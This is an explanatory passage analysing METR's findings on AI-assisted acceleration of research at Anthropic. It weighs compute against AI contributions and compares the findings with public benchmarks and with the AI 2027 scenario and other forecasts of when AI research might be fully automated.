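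His figure conflicts with METR's 80%, but it doesn't contradict METR's statement that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for experiments before the finished model is trained, which a company can increase independently of training compute. METR's statement does rule out an explanation that Todd had raised before the investigation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an apparent speed-up might come from an unusually large and temporary rise in training compute.

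Part of the conflict is about how to divide credit between AI and compute. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made it worthwhile to give its researchers more of them, many of those chips would sit idle without the AI. Many of the AI's ideas would also have gone untested without the chips. Losing either would slow progress by more than its share in the formula. Tadepalli's division is more useful for policy because it shows that limits on R&D compute could slow the loop even if nobody restricted the AI. But he infers the increase in compute from the incentive to increase it. Anthropic's records of its compute for experiments would be better evidence.

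Neither share shows whether the loop sustains itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss, in an entry in METR's *Notes*, a paper that models whether feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A doubling in the rate of progress between two periods isn't enough to establish that, because a one-time speed-up could produce the same ratio. If AI assistance made research twice as fast and then had no further effect, Anthropic's index would follow a steeper straight line and time horizons would double on a new fixed schedule. In a self-sustaining loop, the slope would keep rising as each model sped up work on the next. METR has seen hints that some growth rates rose further in recent months, and lists this as a reason its estimate might be too low.

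### Why the public frontier looks steadier

The best public models show little of this acceleration. Since GPT-5, the highest score on Epoch's index has risen only about 14% faster than its trend since September 2024, whereas METR found an increase of 90% at Anthropic.

Unreleased models explain some of the difference, because Epoch's record can't include them. The two comparisons also use different baselines, with METR's starting in March 2024, before the first reasoning models, and Epoch's starting when those models arrived. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, so a baseline that includes the period before them will tend to be lower.

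Anthropic may also have been catching up. If a company's index rose 8 points a year while it was behind, then 15 a year once it adopted its rivals' methods, its progress would have become 1.9 times as fast without a feedback loop. Epoch's record is consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in June 2024, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 led after that, and Claude Fable 5 led again in June 2026. METR lists an unusually slow start as a reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

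When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two interpretations of the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration and make 1.4 the more trustworthy number. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, in which case its scores better reflect what models can do.

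Applied to the public trend, a speed-up of 1.4 would shorten the doubling time of 80% horizons from 4.3 months to 3.1, and a speed-up of 1.9 would shorten it to 2.3. Horizons would grow about 15-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 37-fold at the faster one. A company can outpace the trend by catching up with the leaders only until it reaches them, so catching up would not easily explain another year of Anthropic scores rising at the faster rate.

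### Forecasts with a shrinking doubling time

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* popularized the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. In its projection of time horizons, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the scenario, AI assistants at a fictional leading company make algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Later systems take over the research entirely.

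Thezvi reads METR's result as several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. METR's multiplier has to be converted before the two can be compared, because it covers all progress and the scenario's covers only algorithms. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling in the pace of total progress, then by the same arithmetic as before it has made algorithmic progress 2.4 to 3 times as fast. In October 2026 that would put Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario or about level with it. But if total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which METR also considers plausible, the multiplier for algorithms is 1.4 to 1.6. *AI 2027* puts that level in early 2026, so Anthropic would be more than half a year behind.

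The scenario is much less accurate for ordinary work, where Naam found its time horizons more than 100 times too long. Both assessments can be right, because agents that often fail can still speed up research.

Forecasters had generally expected less acceleration by now. Thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Ajeya Cotra concluded from the investigation that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

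Predictions of when AI research will be fully automated still differ by years. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. In February 2026, before METR's investigation, Kwa published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. According to METR's notes, it predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

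Todd's date depends on the share of research that AI leads continuing to rise at its recent pace. Even if that share climbs quickly, the remaining work could hold up everything else, as planning and testing do in software companies. METR was told that AI still speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. As long as people have to choose the experiments and judge the results, each research cycle will take at least as long as they need for those steps.
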